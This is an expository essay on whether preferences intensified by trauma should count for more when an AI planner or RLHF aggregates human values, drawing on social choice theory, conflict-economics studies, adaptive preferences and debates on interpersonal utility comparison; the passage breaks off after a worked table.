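# Should Preferences Intensified by Trauma Count for More When an AI System Aggregates Human Values?

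## What is being asked when a machine weighs people's values?

Value aggregation means combining the preferences or values of many people into one ranking, score or decision. Elections do this with ballots and markets with prices. Designers of artificial intelligence (AI) now do it too, because a system that serves many people has to act in one way even when those people disagree. Any aggregation method has to set how much each person counts, and the usual answer is that everyone counts equally.

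Past hardship complicates that answer. A famine survivor may want a secure food supply far more than the neighbours want anything under consideration. That intensity may justify giving the survivor a larger say, or it may be an influence that a fair procedure should exclude. There is no established literature on this exact question. Economists have worked on measuring and comparing desires, moral philosophers on need and distorted preferences, and AI researchers on learning from conflicting human judgements. Answering it requires drawing on all three fields, and often applying an argument to a case its author never discussed.

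### Preferences, utilities and weights

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". So "Ben likes parks" does not state a preference, because it doesn't compare parks with anything, and neither does "parks are better than car parks", because it doesn't say who holds that view.

A utility function turns a person's preferences into numbers, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. On the weakest interpretation, only the order of the numbers matters, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 describe the same person as scores of 300, 2 and 1. Preference intensity is how strongly someone wants one outcome rather than another, and to express it, the size of the gaps between the numbers must matter too. The standard way to give the gaps meaning, which Frank Ramsey pioneered in the 1920s and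 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined in 1944, uses gambles. Suppose Ben likes coffee best, then tea, then water, and we score coffee at 1 and water at 0. We offer him a choice between tea for certain and a lottery between coffee and water, and vary the odds until he no longer cares which he gets. If that happens at an 80% chance of coffee, tea scores 0.8, and Ben's preference for tea over water is four times as intense as his preference for coffee over tea. Because the 0 and the 1 were arbitrary choices, the procedure compares Ben's preferences with each other but can't, by itself, compare them with anyone else's.

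An aggregation rule takes everyone's inputs and returns a collective decision. When the inputs are utilities, the simplest rule is to add up what each option is worth to each person and pick the option with the highest total.

$$u_1(x) + u_2(x) + \ldots + u_n(x)$$

When the numbers measure welfare, this is classical utilitarianism. A weight is a factor that multiplies one person's utilities before they go into the total:

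$$w_1u_1(x) + w_2u_2(x) + \ldots + w_nu_n(x)$$

Voting rules can have weights too, and there is a well-known argument for keeping them equal. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, only simple majority rule gives a result for every possible pattern of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds positively when voters change their minds. Giving one voter more weight violates the requirement to treat voters alike, which theorists call anonymity. The same entry also presents an argument for unequal weights, based on voters' stakes. A voter's stake is the difference in utility between the outcome they prefer and the one they don't. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that when stakes differ, majority voting no longer produces the greatest total utility,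 but voting with weights proportional to stakes does.

### Ana, Ben and Chloe

A town can afford either an emergency food reserve or a park, and it leaves the choice to an AI planner. Ana starved in a siege as a child, and she desperately wants the reserve. Ben and Chloe have never gone hungry. They mildly prefer the park but would not much mind getting the reserve. A future food shortage would affect all three equally, so Ana's preference is stronger because of her past, not because she would go hungrier than the others.

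In a show of hands, the park wins two to one. Many people will feel that the vote leaves out something about Ana that the planner should consider. The planner could include it in at least four places.

One is the measured strength of this particular preference. The planner measures how strongly each resident prefers one option to the other, and records a large gap between the reserve and the park for Ana and small gaps for Ben and Chloe. It gives everyone equal weight. Ana's history explains why her number is large but doesn't otherwise affect the result, so a resident with a happy childhood and an equally strong preference for the park would have just as much influence. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's weights bring the same information into a vote, where ballots record only which option each person prefers. A planner that already sums utilities doesn't need these weights, because the total already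 includes Ana's stake and weighting would count it twice.

Ana's history could instead become a multiplier on everything she wants. The reason might be a finding that the siege left her caring more keenly about everything, or a moral decision by whoever built the planner that the interests of people with hard lives matter more. The formula gives the same total either way, because doubling Ana's utilities has the same effect as doubling her weight. The justifications are still very different, because psychological evidence could support or undermine the finding about Ana but could not settle the moral decision.

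The planner might also test whether the preference should be counted as it stands. Philosophers who equate welfare with getting what one wants run into trouble with misinformed, self-defeating and malevolent wishes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their usual remedy is to filter preferences (the literature says "launder") or refine them first. Filtering excludes some preferences, while refining replaces a person's actual preferences with the ones they would have after proper deliberation, which Richard Arneson describes as deliberation "with full pertinent information, in a calm mood, while thinking clearly". The entry does not discuss trauma, but if terror is what makes Ana want the reserve so badly, requiring a calm mood could reduce her influence. This is the only one of the four routes whose main purpose is to allow for such a reduction. Its known difficulties include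 working out what anyone's ideally considered preferences would be and avoiding paternalism when other people decide which of Ana's wishes are the real ones.

Finally, the planner could treat Ana as a better witness about hunger and her vote as evidence, like a juror's. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if jurors judge independently, and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, then a majority of them is more likely to be right than any single juror, and the chance of a correct verdict approaches certainty as the jury grows. The theorem assumes that jurors are equally competent, but Ana has starved and the others have not, so she may be a better judge of how bad starvation is. Surviving a siege probably tells her less about how likely the next one is. Her extra influence would depend on what she knows, regardless of how calm or desperate she is, and a doctor who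 had worked in famines might get some too. If Ana tells Ben and Chloe about the siege and they change their minds, their preferences now reflect her knowledge, so she no longer needs extra weight.

The claim that Ana should "count for more" has no definite meaning until somebody picks one of these. Suppose the town later has to choose between a swimming pool and a library, and Ana slightly prefers the pool. If only the measured strength of her preferences matters, this preference has a slight effect, but if she carries a multiplier, it outweighs Ben's equally slight preference for the library, which will strike many people as odd. Neither a test of her preference about hunger nor her expertise has any bearing on pools. Two residents could therefore agree that Ana deserves more say over the reserve and then disagree about most of what the planner does afterwards. They could also agree that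 the planner should build the reserve but disagree about whether Ana had any extra weight, because a strong enough preference can win even when everyone's weight is equal. A careless designer could also use several routes at once and count the same siege several times under different descriptions.

### Wishes about one's own life and values about the world

What Ana wants is also ambiguous. She may want the reserve because she cannot bear the thought of being hungry again. Or she may want it because she thinks no child in the town should go through what she did, in which case she would want it just as much if she were moving away next month. The first is a preference about her own life, while the second is a value, a view about how the world should go.

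In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Kenneth Arrow drew a similar line between a person's tastes, which concern their own consumption, and their values, which also include their general standards of equity. He did not think the line was sharp. For example, enjoying the sight of a neighbour's well-kept lawn is very close to enjoying one's own.

Hardship can intensify either kind, and it does not reliably intensify the admirable ones. Another survivor of Ana's siege might strongly wish to keep the besiegers' grandchildren off the town council. That wish has the same origin as Ana's and possibly the same strength, but few people would want a planner to count it. Arrow granted the common intuition that a person's preferences on matters which are "none of his business" should be irrelevant, but he pointed out that deciding which matters those are is itself a value judgement.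 The formal structure of preferences does not distinguish a dislike of factory smoke on one's own land from a distaste for other people's religion on another continent.

The distinction also affects what a large number next to Ana's name would mean. If the planner is adding up how well people's lives go, only her wish about her own life measures what she stands to gain. An Ana who has moved away gets no ordinary benefit from the reserve, however passionately she supports it. If the planner is pooling opinions about what the town should be like, her value belongs in the pool, but it is less clear why its intensity should matter, since people can hold a mistaken conviction as fiercely as a sound one. Arrow thought that a theory of social welfare had to take values into account more than tastes. But he worked only with rankings and assumed that utility was not measurable in any sense relevant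 to the problem, so his support for counting values does not extend to weighting them by intensity.

### Why AI designers face the question

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Iason Gabriel, 2020) describes two ways of combining the views of people who disagree. Under an "aggregationist" approach, the AI system continuously collects people's preferences and combines them as decisions come up. Under a "democratic" approach, people settle the system's principles through voting, discussion and civic engagement, and the system then acts on those principles. Gabriel objects to the aggregationist approach because preferences are often inconsistent and are an unreliable guide to what people really want, and because maximising their satisfaction takes no account of how benefits are distributed. Voting on principles can express equality through one person, one vote, and can give the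 result a legitimacy that a calculation lacks, although Gabriel concedes that the paradoxes of voting may recur when people vote on principles.

The choice is practical because the common methods for training language models already aggregate preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns from their choices to score answers (usually using a formula called the Bradley-Terry model), and training then pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this approach treats the people comparing answers as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. If Ana were one of those people, the approach would treat her desperation as part of the noise. Halpern and colleagues add that a written "constitution"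 of principles for a model also comes from aggregation, so a developer who moves from preferences to principles still has to decide whose views shape the principles, and by how much.

Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that who has standing, how a system measures people's inputs and which rule combines them are all moral choices. In their view, using a collective procedure only moves those choices, often to somewhere harder to inspect. They single out anonymity, the requirement that a rule ignore whose input is whose, as difficult in moral settings. A group ordering lunch may reasonably defer to the person whose birthday it is, and lived experience shapes how people see moral questions. They ask when such facts justify special priority but offer no rule for deciding.

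Under the democratic approach, Ana, Ben and Chloe would each have one vote on the planner's principles, and Ana could try to persuade the others by telling them about the siege. The town might still adopt a principle that favours her. One candidate Gabriel lists would add up everyone's interests but give extra weight to those of the worst-off. If they chose it, the residents would have to decide whether Ana, who starved fifty years ago but eats as well as her neighbours today, is among the worst-off.

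## How does hardship change what people want, and how strongly?

Ana's story assumes that starving in childhood can leave an adult wanting a secure food supply far more than her neighbours do. Economists have traditionally treated a person's preferences as fixed, at least in the short run, but over the past two decades many have gone to places hit by war or disaster to test whether hardship changes them. They mostly measured how willing people are to take risks, how patient they are, and how much they will give up for others. Because these studies did not measure how badly survivors want the thing they once lacked, they are only indirect evidence about Ana's case.

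Hardship could also affect support for an emergency food reserve indirectly, by changing how people feel about risk and waiting. The reserve is a kind of insurance, since the town gives up a park now for protection against a shortage that may never come. Other things equal, people should want it more if they dislike risk and less if they are impatient or enjoy a gamble. Researchers have found that hardship can shift these attitudes in either direction, so it could make a survivor want the reserve more or less.

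### Does violence make people more cautious?

*Violent conflict and behavior* (Voors, Nillesen and colleagues, 2012), an early study, looked at Burundi, where a civil war killed more than 300,000 people. In 2009, several years after the worst fighting, the researchers had about 300 heads of household play games for real money. The players came from 35 rural communities, 24 of which had suffered violence. In one game, they chose repeatedly between a sure sum and a 30% chance of a larger one, and the researchers scored their willingness to gamble from 0 to 3. The score was 0.05 to 0.08 points higher for each additional 1% of a community's population that had died in attacks. A community that had lost a tenth of its people would score at least half a point higher than one that had lost nobody, a large difference given the average score of 1.9. The effect did not appear when players stood to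 lose money rather than win it.

The main weakness is that nobody had played these games before the war. Voors and colleagues argue that the violence was largely indiscriminate, so the communities attacked should otherwise resemble the others, and their checks on older survey data broadly support this. They also concede that they observed behaviour, not preferences. Survivors may have gambled more because they had learned something, or because the war had changed village life, and the data can't fully separate these explanations from a change in what people want.

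A study in Kenya found the opposite, that violence after the 2007 election sharply increased risk aversion. The violence interrupted a survey of more than 5,000 young people, so Jakiela and Ozier (2019), in *The Impact of Violence on Individual Risk Preferences*, could compare those who happened to answer before it with those who answered after. The survey measured risk aversion with hypothetical lottery questions, but the answers did predict who migrated and who started a business.

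*Violence, Emotional Distress and Induced Changes in Risk Attitudes* (Moya, 2012) also found more caution, in Colombia. Moya compared 285 rural households that violence had driven from their homes with 319 that had stayed put in neighbouring municipalities. Participants picked one of six lotteries, from a small certain payment to a large risky one, with two to five days' wages at stake. Displaced people chose safer lotteries whether or not they knew the odds, but not when the choice was framed in terms of losses. Their caution was associated with phobic anxiety, a persistent fear of ordinary situations that can bring back traumatic memories, as measured by a 90-item symptom questionnaire. Nearly half of the displaced households had fled within the previous year, and Moya estimated that the extra caution took more than three years to disappear. The published version, *Violence, psychological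 trauma, and risk attitudes* (2018), also reports a temporary effect and traces it to severe anxiety disorders.

Moya inferred the fading by comparing households that had fled at different times, rather than following the same people as they recovered. Fighting during the fieldwork also made some of the planned communities inaccessible. But Moya reasonably criticizes the Burundi study for averaging violence over whole villages and measuring risk-taking years later. If anxiety causes the caution, a study with that design could easily miss it.

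Living amid a conflict may also affect people differently from suffering its violence directly. Kibris and Uler found that men became more tolerant of risk as their exposure to an armed conflict environment increased, but that those with direct traumatic experiences of violence became extremely risk averse. This difference would partly reconcile the findings from Burundi and Colombia. It would also mean that a planner could infer little from knowing that Ana lived in a besieged city, and would need to know what happened to her there.

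In Afghanistan, violence made a detectable difference to people's choices about risk only when they had just recalled something frightening. Callen, Isaqzadeh and colleagues (2014), in *Violence and Risk Preference*, interviewed civilians near 278 polling centres and used military records to identify the centres with a successful attack within a kilometre. Before asking about lotteries, they had a random third of people describe a frightening event from the past year and the rest describe a happy or ordinary one. The 816 people in the main analysis valued a certain 150 Afghanis (about a day's wages) as highly as a 62% chance of 450, although a 33% chance of 450 has the same expected value. When the 150 was instead one of two prizes in a gamble, their choices implied that they valued it much less. Callen and colleagues call this gap a preference for certainty. It was about six percentage points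 larger among people who had both lived near an attack and just recalled something frightening, but neither had much effect alone.

*Violence and Risk Preference* concluded that violence had changed how people respond to reminders, but not their risk preferences as such. If the same is true of Ana, the strength of her wish may depend on whether the planner asks her on the anniversary of the siege. However, the choices were hypothetical, and 900 of the 2,027 people approached declined to take part. In a comment on the paper, Vieider (2018) also showed that random answers could produce the same pattern. Someone who answers at random will tend to switch near the middle of each list of choices, and the formulas then convert those switches into an apparent taste for certainty. Results from Vieider's redesigned lists favoured this explanation, so frightening memories may simply have made some survivors'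 answers more erratic.

Averaged across studies, hardship has very little effect on people's willingness to take risks. In a student meta-analysis of how shocks affect risk-taking, Baumann (2016) found that about a quarter of studies reported more risk-taking, another quarter reported no effect or mixed effects, and the rest reported less. The overall effect was −0.043 standard deviations, with very large differences between studies. Strong effects in opposite directions could be cancelling out, so the average doesn't show that hardship leaves people's attitudes to risk unchanged. But a planner that knew only that a resident had been through something terrible would have almost no basis for predicting whether that resident had become more or less willing to take risks.

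### Patience and generosity

The evidence on patience is also conflicting. In Burundi, Voors and colleagues asked players how much extra money would persuade them to wait two weeks for a payment. Players required 40% more on average, and this figure was about 1.2 percentage points higher for each additional 1% of their community that had been killed. The relationship was clear only after the researchers adjusted for other household and community characteristics. A household's own experience of violence did not reliably predict its patience.

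A team that overlaps with Kibris and Uler reached the opposite conclusion about Turkish men who had served as conscripts. In *Identifying the Impact of Exposure to Armed Conflict on Individual Preferences*, Kıbrıs, Cesur and colleagues (2025) found that exposure to conflict made the men more patient as well as more tolerant of risk. The researchers attribute this to post-traumatic growth, specifically a stronger sense of agency. Conscripts who came home may differ from villagers whose homes were attacked, both in what they experienced and in what they could do about it.

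Two recent studies give better evidence of cause and effect. According to *Intimate partner violence and women's economic preferences* (2025), programmes that cut the probability of abuse by almost 20% also made women more patient. The programmes may have changed more in the women's lives than the violence, but the result suggests that some effects of hardship on preferences are reversible. *Identifying Time Preference Shocks* (2026) uses repeated surveys from before and after an Italian earthquake, which most war studies lack. Survivors became more risk averse but returned to their earlier level after two survey waves, while the change in how they traded off money now against money later persisted.

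The overall evidence on generosity was less encouraging in 2025 than in 2016. Bauer, Blattman and colleagues (2016) pooled 16 papers in *Can War Foster Cooperation?* and concluded that people who have lived through wartime violence tend to behave more cooperatively afterwards. In Sierra Leone, for example, people from households that the war had directly harmed were 6.5 percentage points more likely to attend community meetings. Similarly, Voors and colleagues had found that players from harder-hit communities in Burundi gave up more money for an anonymous partner. But that partner came from their own community, and Bauer and colleagues already suspected that the extra kindness might not extend to people outside the group.

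In *Attitudinal and Behavioral Legacies of Wartime Violence*, Barceló (2025) then reanalysed the original data from 172 studies in more than 50 countries. The apparent rise in altruism was small, at 0.05 standard deviations, and it disappeared in the studies with stronger causal designs. Hostility towards former enemies rose by 0.07 standard deviations, and this result held in those studies too. Survivors also identified more strongly with their own side. These attitudes showed little sign of fading, although only about a quarter of the studies measured them more than twenty years after the violence. *The impact of exposure to armed conflict on altruistic and parochial preferences*, by Kibris, Pickard and Uler, reports a donation experiment in which exposure to conflict likewise reduced gifts to people outside the group, mainly because of war traumas.

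Barceló's results come closest to Ana's situation because they concern feelings about the source of the harm. They give little support to the idea that suffering mostly intensifies wishes like hers. They suggest that war more predictably produces survivors who want to keep the besiegers' grandchildren off the town council than survivors who want to feed every child. The average effects are small, though. A shift of 0.07 standard deviations leaves the attitudes of victims and non-victims overlapping almost completely, and many individual survivors will be nothing like the average.

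### Caring more about one thing, or about everything

Suppose the siege did make Ana care more about food. She might now care less about other things (reallocation), or she might care more about everything in the same proportions (amplification). What the town builds can depend on which of these happened. The table shows how much Ana values three projects, on the large assumption that the planner can put everyone's numbers on a common scale.

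| | Food reserve | Park | Swimming pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the siege | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| After reallocation | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| After amplification | 8 | 6 | 6 |

Suppose Ben and Chloe each prefer the park to the reserve by 2, for a total of 4. Before the siege, Ana would have preferred the reserve by only 1, and the park would have won. After reallocation she prefers the reserve by 7, so it wins. After amplification she also values the reserve at 8, but she values the park at 6, so she prefers the reserve by only 2 and the park wins. When the town later considers the pool, Ana values it at 1 after reallocation and at 6 after amplification. Reallocation gives her more influence over food and less over everything else, while amplification gives her more influence over everything.

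The field studies can detect changes in proportion but not changes in overall scale. Callen and colleagues' method makes the reason easy to see. They looked for the probability *q* at which a person is indifferent between 150 Afghanis for certain and a gamble that pays 450 with probability *q* and otherwise nothing. If *v* is the value the person places on each sum, and trauma multiplies all of those values by *k*, the point of indifference satisfies

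$$k\,v(150) = q\,k\,v(450) + (1-q)\,k\,v(0)$$

and *k* cancels. Someone who now cares ten times as much about every outcome gives exactly the same answers as before. As with the gambles that scored Ben's drinks, the method compares a person's preferences only with each other. The games in Burundi have the same limitation. A player weighs money tomorrow against money in two weeks, or her own payoff against her partner's, and doubling both sides leaves the choice as it was.

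The studies therefore can't establish pure reallocation either. If Ana's values had gone from 4, 3 and 3 to 8, 3 and 3, she would care more about food and no less about parks and pools. But she would make the same choices as someone with values of about 5.7, 2.1 and 2.1, who has the same total as Ana had before the siege and has only moved some of it to food. An experimenter could establish that Ana now valued food more relative to parks and pools. Choices alone could not show whether she valued parks and pools less than before, because that depends on the overall scale of her values.

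Barceló's findings are consistent with hardship mostly changing the relative strength of people's preferences. Hostility towards the wartime enemy rose, while attitudes to minorities, democracy and punishment hardly changed. None of these studies gives comparable evidence that trauma makes people want everything more, and clinical experience gives reason to doubt that it generally does. Post-traumatic stress disorder can involve constant alertness to danger, but its recognised symptoms also include emotional numbness and a loss of interest in activities the person used to love, so *k* would be below one for a numb survivor.

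### People who learn to want less

Hardship can also remove a particular desire. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster modelled adaptive preferences on Aesop's fox, who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. People who can't have something often stop wanting it, without noticing the change, because wanting it in vain is painful. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want what one can get, as a Stoic might, and from learning by experience that the thing is not so good. The fox has not tasted the grapes, and he would probably want them again if someone lowered the branch. Elster argued against utilitarianism that if a lack of options can remove a desire, a society can't prove that it is just by pointing out that its members have what they want.

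Amartya Sen argued in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) that people with little hope of improvement come to terms with their situation, take pleasure in small mercies and don't complain. He used this to explain the results of a survey in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although widows were an especially deprived group in India at the time. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum described women in a desert region of Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but who apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme reached them. Sen and Nussbaum both concluded that a society should judge how people are doing by what they are able to do and be, and not only by how satisfied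 they feel.

This is a serious problem for any rule that gives more influence to stronger desires. Suppose another survivor, Dora, starved in the same siege for as long as Ana. Ana came out of it determined never to go hungry again, but Dora came out expecting little from life and now prefers the reserve to the park by only 1. With Ana in the town (after reallocation), the reserve beats the park by 7 to 4. If Dora replaces her, the park wins by 4 to 1. The siege did the same harm to both women, yet the planner's decision depends entirely on how each coped. Anyone who wants Ana to have a larger say because she suffered should therefore be uneasy about using intensity as the measure.

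There is some evidence that violence can produce a slightly different kind of resignation. Moya and Carter (2014), in *Violence and the Formation of Hopelessness and Pessimistic Prospects of Upward Mobility*, found that Colombian victims of more severe violence rated their long-run chance of being in extreme poverty more than twice as high as victims of less severe violence did. Depression and psychological trauma helped explain the difference. These are expectations rather than wishes, so a person may want to escape poverty as much as ever but see no point in asking.

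In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader argues that writers on adaptive preferences too often picture deprived people as having lost the ability to judge what is good for them. A woman who eats last and least may believe she deserves as much food as anyone else, but decide not to fight for it because she expects to lose the protection of her husband's family if she does. She is making the best of bad options, and she may be resisting elsewhere in ways outsiders don't see. Khader accepts that some preferences formed under deprivation are bad for the people who hold them. She proposes that outsiders treat a preference as suspect when it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, arose in conditions that work against flourishing, and would probably change under better ones. Even then, she wants outsiders to deliberate with the person rather than overrule her.

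Khader's objection is persuasive for many standard cases, and it makes the planner's job harder. Dora may have stopped wanting security, she may still want it but doubt that the reserve would feed people like her, or she may have traded it away for something she needs more. The planner records a 1 in each case. If it raised the number for every survivor who reports a weak preference, it would also override those who have thought about it and prefer a park. Asking what Dora would want after recovery and reflection might separate these cases, but that method has its own difficulties.

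### When the same distress gets a lower number

Instead of inferring intensity from choices, a planner could ask people to rate their feelings from 0 to 10. Ratings might even reveal amplification, since a person can give higher numbers to everything. But hardship can change how people use the scale as well as how they feel. Health researchers call this response shift, and Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz set out the standard account of it in 1999. A patient's priorities may change during an illness, which resembles reallocation, and so may the patient's idea of a good life. The patient's internal standards may also change (recalibration), so that the same number no longer stands for the same feeling.

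Suppose that a rumour of food shortages causes Ana and Ben exactly the same distress, 40 units on an imaginary perfect meter. Each rates their distress out of 10, where 10 is the worst they can realistically picture, and scales everything else in proportion. Ben has had a comfortable life, and the worst he can picture is 50 units. Ana remembers the siege, and her worst is 80.

$$\text{Ben: } 10 \times \tfrac{40}{50} = 8 \qquad\qquad \text{Ana: } 10 \times \tfrac{40}{80} = 5$$

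A planner that added up the ratings would count Ben's distress as 60% greater than Ana's, although the two are equal. Ana's distress would have to reach 64 units before she reported an 8. Her past has reduced her influence on the total but not the strength of her feelings, and neither she nor Ben has lied or misunderstood the question. People who rate an AI system's answers about something they have lived through could recalibrate in the same way.

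The planner has no such meter. It has only Ben's 8 and Ana's 5, and Ana may really be less upset, perhaps because she has survived worse and knows that she can cope. In that case her 5 is accurate and correcting it would be a mistake. Health researchers try to distinguish a change in feeling from a change in standards with a "then-test", in which they ask patients after treatment to rate their earlier condition again. If a patient rated her fatigue at 7 before treatment and now rates that same fatigue at 4, her standards have probably changed. She may also just remember it badly, which is the usual objection to the test. Even with perfect memory, the then-test compares a patient only with her earlier self, so it could not show the planner how Ana's 5 compares with Ben's 8.

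## Can one person's desperation be compared with another's wish?

To decide between Ben's 8 and Ana's 5, the planner needs an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person gains, loses or wants more than another. People make these comparisons all the time, for example when a parent decides which crying child to comfort first. But since the 1930s many economists have doubted that any evidence could support such judgements. If they are right, the planner couldn't learn even from better data whether Ana wants the reserve more than Ben wants the park.

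### Robbins and the Brahmin

The doubt owes much of its influence to the economist Lionel Robbins (1932), who was attacking a popular argument for redistributing income. It assumes that the more of something people have, the less they value a little more of it, so an extra pound matters less to a person when they are rich than when they are poor. Supporters of redistribution concluded that it also matters less to a rich person than to a different person who is poor, so transfers from rich to poor raise total utility as long as production doesn't suffer. Robbins called such conclusions "entirely unwarranted by any doctrine of scientific economics".

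He objected to comparing satisfaction between people. Observers can find out how somebody ranks their options. But if two people disagree about which of them gets more satisfaction from the same income, neither can look into the other's mind to measure it, and nothing they buy or sell will settle the question. Ana's case has the same problem, because evidence of how the siege changed her compares her only with her earlier self, not with Ben.

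Robbins did not want people to stop making comparisons. In a 1938 comment, reprinted as *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1997), he recalled a story about an Indian official who tried to explain utilitarianism to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin objected that he was ten times as capable of happiness as the untouchable over there. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he realised that he could not prove him wrong scientifically. He preferred to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, which he regarded as an ethical assumption. He also thought that his disagreement with more optimistic economists had "very slender" practical implications. That may be true of tax policy, where both sides were willing to assume that people are much alike, but the disagreement matters in Ana's case because the question is whether a terrible experience has made her different.

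### Why Ana's choices can't reveal her scale

The mathematics of utility contains a precise version of Robbins's problem. With coffee at 1 and water at 0, Ben's gambles put tea at 0.8. With coffee at 50 and water at 20, they would have put tea at 44, and the new numbers would describe Ben just as well. More generally, suppose that a function *u* represents somebody's choices among gambles, and replace it with *au* + *b*, where *a* is any positive number and *b* is any number at all. For a gamble that gives outcomes *x*₁ to *x*ₘ with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₘ, the new expected utility is

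$$p_1[a\,u(x_1)+b]+\ldots+p_m[a\,u(x_m)+b]=a\,[p_1u(x_1)+\ldots+p_mu(x_m)]+b$$

because the probabilities add up to 1. The replacement multiplies every gamble's score by the same positive number and shifts it by the same amount, so the gambles stay in the same order. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also proved the converse, that any two functions representing the same preferences among gambles differ only by some *a* and *b*. Ana's choices can therefore fix everything about her utility function except its scale and its starting point.

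The planner needs the scale to add people's utilities together. Suppose it records that Ana prefers the reserve by 1, while Ben and Chloe each prefer the park by 2. The park wins by 4 to 1. If we multiply all of Ana's utilities by ten, she would still make the same choices, including between gambles, but the reserve would win by 10 to 4. Bigger studies of people's choices after a war or disaster could not show which scale is right.

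Moving the starting point of Ana's scale by adding 100 to all her utilities raises the totals for the reserve and the park equally, so it doesn't affect which one wins, but it could reverse a judgement about whether Ana or Ben is worse off. John Harsanyi, an economist who long defended interpersonal comparisons, explains in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008) that utilitarians need to compare differences in utility, while anyone who gives priority to the worst-off needs to compare levels. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Harvey Lederman, in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (2016), give an example of comparing differences, in which a donor who spends $5 on a mosquito net loses far less than the child can expect to gain. Their example of comparing levels, from another paper, is that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave. "Ana's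 desire is stronger" is a claim about differences, and it could be true even if her life is now going better than Ben's.

Even if we can compare how strongly two people want something, we might not know who would benefit more from getting it. Arthur Pigou pointed out in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1951) that the satisfaction people get from fulfilling a desire isn't always proportional to its intensity. For example, Ana may desperately want the reserve filled but feel no safer once it is.

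### Harsanyi's judge

Harsanyi thought economists had greatly exaggerated the difficulty of such comparisons. Somebody with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert can usually judge sensibly which friend would enjoy it most. In his chapter of *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), he calls the method imaginative empathy. A judge imagines being in another person's position, with their tastes, education, social background and psychological make-up, and asks how much satisfaction each option would bring. So Ben has to imagine a food shortage as somebody who once starved, rather than as himself with his own comfortable past.

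In Harsanyi's notation, *A* stands for a person's circumstances, and *R* is a list of the characteristics that explain why that person's utility function differs from other people's. The utility of person *i* is then

$$U_i(A)=V(A,R_i)$$

where *V* represents the psychological laws that determine how much satisfaction a given kind of person gets from given circumstances. Because *R* already contains everything that makes people differ, *V* is the same for everyone.

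Harsanyi expected *R* to sum up the effects of genes, education and life experience, so a traumatic history is exactly the kind of thing that belongs in it. To compare Ana with Ben, the judge asks which of these is larger:

$$V(\text{reserve},R_{Ana})-V(\text{park},R_{Ana})\quad\text{or}\quad V(\text{park},R_{Ben})-V(\text{reserve},R_{Ben})$$

If the siege intensified Ana's desire for the reserve, the left-hand difference will be larger as a result. The judge takes full account of how the suffering affected her but gives her preference no extra weight for the suffering itself.

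Nobody knows *V*. Harsanyi accepted that judges have to rely on their own imperfect estimates and will make significant errors, especially about people from very different backgrounds, but a mistaken judgement can still be meaningful. To justify assuming a common *V*, he appealed to a "similarity postulate": once we have allowed for the known differences between two people, it is reasonable to assume that they react to a given situation in much the same way. No observation can test this directly, but Harsanyi argued that everybody already relies on it. A world in which all other people were unfeeling robots would look just like ours, and we reject that possibility because it would be arbitrary to assume such a hidden difference between ourselves and people who behave as we do. He thought it illogical to accept that Ben gets some satisfaction from a good dinner and then refuse to estimate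 how much.

This is a fair reply to the Brahmin, who had no evidence for his tenfold difference, but it helps much less with Ana. The postulate rules out hidden differences between people who are alike in every known respect, and the siege is a known difference between Ana and Ben. The judge has to make some allowance for it. Depending on *V*, that could mean doubling Ana's utilities, halving them (she might be numb) or leaving them alone. But the judge can't infer the scale of *V* from her choices any more than the scale of *u*.

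### Would every judge agree?

Harsanyi also hoped to base comparisons on preferences alone. In this version of the method, the judge ranks pairs that each combine a set of circumstances with the whole character and history of the person living in them. For example, the judge might rank "being Ana, with Ana's past, in a town with a reserve" against "being Ben, with Ben's past, in a town with a park". Philosophers call these rankings extended preferences. Ranking both lives puts them on one scale, and if the judge also ranks gambles between such lives, the judge can compare how much better one life is than another.

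But Ana and Ben might rank the pairs differently, so Harsanyi needed a reason to expect agreement. His reason was that preferences have causes. If two judges disagree about whether a life of adventure is better than a quiet one, something in their genes or upbringing must explain the disagreement. He argued that if we add those causes to the descriptions of the lives, the judges will agree.

John Broome showed why this fails in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference* (1993). Broome would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values, and he expects a financial adviser to prefer the reverse. Describing the two lives more fully, including how each person acquired their values, gives neither of them a reason to change their preference. Broome's upbringing still influences how he ranks the lives, even when it is part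 of what he is ranking.

The same confusion can arise in the algebra. Suppose that childhood hunger makes people care more about food security relative to parks, and let *s* measure the strength of this effect for a person. If the person has *f* units of food security and *p* units of park, we could write their utility as *sf* + *p*, or divide by *s* and write it as *f* + *p*/*s*. Because *s* is a fixed positive number for each person, dividing by it only changes the scale. Both formulas predict the same choices for any given person, and both imply that hunger shifts those choices towards food. Now let *s* be 4 for Ana and ½ for Ben and Chloe, and let the town choose between one unit of *f* (the reserve) and one unit of *p* (the park).

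| Formula | Ana | Ben and Chloe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *sf* + *p* | Reserve by 3 | Park by 0.5 each | Reserve wins, 3 to 1 |
| *f* + *p*/*s* | Reserve by 0.75 | Park by 1 each | Park wins, 2 to 0.75 |

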